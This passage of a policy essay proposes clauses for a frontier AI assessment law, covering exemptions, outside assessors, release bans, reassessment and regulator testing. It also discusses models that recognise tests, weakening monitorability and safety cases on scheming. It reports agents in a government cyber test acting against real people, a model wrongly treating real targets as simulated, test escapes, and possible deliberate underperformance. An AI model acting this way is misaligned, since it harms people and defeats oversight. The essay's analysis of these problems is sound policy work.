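> (2) A developer that considers a model or an update exempt must publish a statement before releasing or using it. The statement must give the facts behind that view, and a named executive must sign it. Without a statement, the exemption does not apply.

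There is little evidence for this repair. US agencies already have to publish a justification when they decide that a use in a listed category is not high-impact, but Customs and Border Protection relabelled its travel tool without giving one. The last sentence of the clause addresses that case by making the exemption depend on giving a justification.

When Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, it explained its position on new risk evaluations only after a journalist asked. Under the clause, an executive would have had to explain beforehand why a large gain in reasoning scores needed no new assessment.

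Developers could respond with stock phrases, as US agencies often did when they removed the high-impact label from a tool. A signed statement of fact is still easier to prove false than silence. It also takes little time to write, which is a better argument for this clause than the evidence is.

### Who checks

The earlier cases support access to inside information more consistently than any other design choice. GAO, in its review of Homeland Security, and the Dutch Court of Audit both found problems that readers of the public entries could not have seen.

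The evidence is mixed on whether auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting gave failing audits to two clients, X and Pornhub, so a paid auditor can be strict. But X then changed auditors, and some New York employers declined to post audits they had paid for. The greater danger is therefore that a company can replace a strict auditor or withhold the report.

> (3) The regulator assigns an outside assessor and pays it from a levy on developers. The assessor decides what to examine and may see unreleased models, training records and internal safety decisions. It publishes its findings, and the developer may redact only details that would compromise security or trade secrets.

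Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system. Lorica has no such interest and is also worried about this dependence. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

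A law should not require more certainty than assessors can provide. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the highest level reached in current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

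The main objection to clause (3) is that there are too few qualified assessors, and the EU's code of practice already makes an exception for this. A weak assessor chosen by the regulator might do a worse job on a difficult model than a good firm chosen by the developer.

### What happens after a bad result

New York's audit law imposes no consequence for a bad result, and US agencies can waive their own duty to stop using a system. A requirement meant to have consequences has to address both problems, as well as the possibility that auditors will decline to make a judgment, as some did in the EU.

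> (4) The developer may not release the model, or use it internally except for testing, if the assessor finds that the model can carry out any task on the regulator's list of dangerous tasks despite its safeguards. The same applies if the assessor cannot reach a conclusion. Only the regulator may grant an exception, and it must publish its reasons.

The TikTok Lite case shows that the prospect of a forced stop can change a decision quickly, but TikTok had no assessment. The seven earlier mandates offer no example of a system that stopped because it crossed a limit set in advance, so the argument for such a limit rests mostly on reasoning. One reason to put the limit in law is that developers can change limits they set themselves, and several have weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

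A limit also gives the developer a reason to avoid finding problems. Canada's questionnaire has a mild version of this flaw, because a team that doesn't know the answer to a risk question chooses the lowest-scoring option. Under clause (4), not knowing leads to delay instead, and someone other than the developer looks for problems.

The delay would be expensive if the assessor was slow or wrong. Lorica regards short delays to finish safety testing as a reasonable compromise but thinks coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition. A deadline for the assessor would help, but if a missed deadline counted as a pass, developers would have a reason to obstruct the work.

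### When the model changes

Many New York bias audits did not identify the software version, so readers could not tell whether the employer still used the tool the auditor had tested. Frontier models change faster than hiring tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

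> (5) An assessment covers one identified version of a model. It lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or access, or removes a safeguard. The assessor may renew it after checking only what has changed.

SB 53 requires less. According to a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a developer must update its framework at least once a year and publish a transparency report at or before deployment. Between those dates, the developer mostly decides for itself whether a change matters.

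There is little direct evidence that reassessment works. The nearest example is a promise by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to retrain and retest its fraud model. AI systems change quickly, which makes reassessment both necessary and difficult. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes six people who each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing one published argument about one model. A three-month review that began when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 would have ended in early December, after outside testers had already examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A full-time team could work faster but still could not fully review every update, so the clause allows partial reviews.

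### A regulator that can run its own tests

The Commission could use test purchases in its case against Temu, while New York City had little more than the documents that employers posted.

> (6) The regulator may test any covered model, including an unreleased one, without notice, and may require the developer to repeat any test whose results it has reported.

Britain has a public body with the skills for this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Set up in 2023, it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But its access appears to depend on developers' cooperation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic gave that model only to US testing organisations before release, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test a version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, before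 release.

It is not clear why Anthropic left the institute out. Over the summer the US government had restricted exports of an earlier generation of the model, so export policy may have been part of the reason. If so, a British law with a clause like (6) might not have been enough, because the developer would have faced conflicting instructions from two governments.

Government testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. A regulator with the power in clause (6) would need security at least as good as the developer's,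 and an outside body to check that security. Lorica adds that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Clause (6) is still one of the better-supported repairs, because the Temu purchases produced evidence that neither a company's assessment nor an ordinary audit had supplied.

### Few developers and rare disasters

Most of the earlier mandates covered many systems and harms that were frequent but individually small. Few companies build frontier models, and the worst harms those models could cause are rare or have never happened.

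The small number of developers makes coverage easier to establish. A regulator could write to each one by name, which New York City could not do with employers that use hiring software. The regulator would still not know how many unreleased models and updates each company had, and clauses (1) and (2) would only partly reveal this. With so few companies, it would also be hard to find a comparison group the law did not cover.

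A bigger problem in judging whether a law works is that the worst harms are rare. A benefit office that investigates 10,000 flagged claims in a year and records the outcomes can estimate its share of wrong flags to within about one percentage point. But suppose a frontier AI law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 99% with it, so ten such years would be little evidence that the law had worked. At 95% confidence, they would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%.

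Regulators would therefore have to count less serious events. SB 53 requires developers to report few of them, and a state official said even the Hugging Face hack fell below its threshold. If developers had to report every escape from a test environment, regulators could at least see whether escapes were becoming more or less common. They would still need to interpret the count carefully, because a company that monitors its models well will find more escapes than one that doesn't.

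Unlike hiring tools, frontier models can also become better at evading their users between yearly audits. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers actively work to introduce abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, whose absence a safety argument may depend on. Those abilities make the product more useful, so developers can make an old assessment wrong by improving their product for commercial reasons.

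### Models that recognise tests

A benefit office's scoring model processes an auditor's sample claim exactly as it processes a real one. Frontier models increasingly consider whether someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in an assessment than in real use. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass an assessment and cause harm afterwards.

On 2 December 2026, AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that "several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening". Monitoring usually means that another AI model reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to catch misbehaviour. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs of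 one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure makes good results hard to interpret, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The model was in fact being tested, and if it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both. After the institute's cybersecurity incident, the institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

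A simple calculation shows why clause (4) matters. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If most dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous, hardly better than the 10% without testing.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the institute's incident by recreating the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer should not be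 able to set aside a failed test under clause (4) by arguing that the model thought its targets were simulated.

Legislators could also require developers to report how easy their models are to oversee. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. It recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. An assessor could then report how often a model treated a situation as a possible test, and give its good results less weight accordingly. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

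### Safety cases

Some developers and researchers want a different kind of document, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them.

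Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show that combination of abilities.
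3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm in this way.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case from outside, with little involvement from DeepMind. They challenged the first step by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. Neither required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. On the second step, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

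Other gaps resemble those in the earlier mandates. The case did not define severe harm, identify which employees would use the model, or specify how long it would remain valid. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

Because DeepMind set out its reasoning step by step and published it, outsiders could find the weak steps. Canada's mostly closed questions about the visa triage system gave readers much less to dispute. But DeepMind published voluntarily, and the review describes no change to the model or its deployment. A law that required safety cases but not publication or outside review could easily lose the benefit of outside scrutiny.

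Promising a safety case is also much easier than writing one. Anthropic has promised that once its models can do certain research work, it will write "an affirmative case" explaining how it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% for evidence that such assurance processes would be sufficient, because the company had not explained in enough detail how it would demonstrate this.

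Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing the finished engine is only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases tend to concentrate on whether testers can find a problem just before deployment, which they warn could produce "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. The US State Department's electronic passport supports their argument, because public criticism came too late to affect the choice of chip.

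A safety case would fit best into the rewritten clause as the document the assessor tries to refute under clause (3). The developer would start writing it before training and state which decision it supports and which changes would make it lapse. It could not replace the assessor, because people are badly placed to find the flaws in their own arguments.

### Disclosure now, stricter rules later

Supporters of a disclosure-first approach would consider most of the rewritten clause premature because lawmakers do not yet know which tests predict danger or which safeguards work. They would first make companies reveal what they do, then use that information to write better rules. California has largely taken this view. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, SB 53 reflects a belief that disclosure can create "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need".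 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise recommends transparency and adverse event reporting, with thresholds that can adapt over time, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

The political history of earlier mandates supports this position. The US inventories have lasted through changes of government, while Colorado replaced its more demanding law before it applied to anyone. Disclosure rules have also sometimes become stricter. Britain made its voluntary register mandatory for central departments, and Canada closed several gaps in its directive in 2023.

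Yet governments have also loosened their first rules, as the White House and New York City did, so weak rules do not reliably become stricter. A legislature that starts with disclosure requirements could set a date by which it must vote on stricter duties, and state in advance what evidence would justify them.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about disclosure of training data, argues that a disclosure rule produces accountability only if it has a clear goal, information that serves that goal, and enforcement. Brundage and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so even an honest public report leaves most readers unable to judge safety.

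### Liability or licensing instead of assessment

Others would let companies choose their own precautions but make them pay for the damage they cause. They argue that a company expecting a large enough bill has a reason to be careful, and that it knows its system better than an official who reads its forms. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, attributes a version of this argument to the investor Joe Lonsdale. Senator Josh Hawley has demanded that AI companies be "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do", though he did not offer this as a reason to avoid regulation.

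Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, agrees that companies should be liable but does not think this removes the need for regulation. He argues that liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. Lorica raises two practical difficulties. When an AI product causes harm, a court has to separate faults in the model from mistakes by the company that deployed it. Mandatory insurance might put a price on the risk in advance, but insurers have little historical data to base that price on.

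Employers in New York seem to have feared lawsuits more than fines, but the fear of lawsuits also appears to have led some of them to withhold their audits. Liability alone might likewise discourage AI companies from recording what they find. For the gravest harms, compensation also comes too late and could exceed everything the company owns.

Under a licensing scheme, a developer may not proceed until a regulator agrees. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, and liability for harm. None of the seven earlier mandates was a licensing scheme, so they provide little evidence about whether one would work. But a licensing body would still need an assessment to decide who gets a licence, which would again raise the questions of who writes it and who checks it. Clause (4) already comes close to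 requiring a licence for each model.

### Keeping immature tests out of the law

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but object to a proposal to turn the arguments in them into fixed standards, because "hard standards are rigid and static". In the safety-case tradition, the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that its particular system meets it. They do not oppose legal duties as such. Lorica is more sceptical of new law. He would by default apply existing laws to AI products, sector by sector, but makes an exception for concrete security requirements on AI companies.

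New York's hiring law is the best evidence for their concern. The city's rules prescribed a formula, and auditors applied it, in one case to randomly generated scores. An official test of dangerous AI abilities could go wrong in the same way and would probably become outdated faster, particularly if models learn to recognise it.

Leaving the standard open also causes problems. Facebook's auditor, for example, accepted the company's own definition of "timely". The rewritten clause tries to avoid both problems by fixing in law who assesses a model, when, and what happens afterward, while letting the regulator revise the list of dangerous tasks. The Commission did something similar with its guidelines on protecting children, which most platforms now use to assess themselves. A regulator under political pressure could shorten the list, so the law should require it to publish its reasons for removing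 any task.
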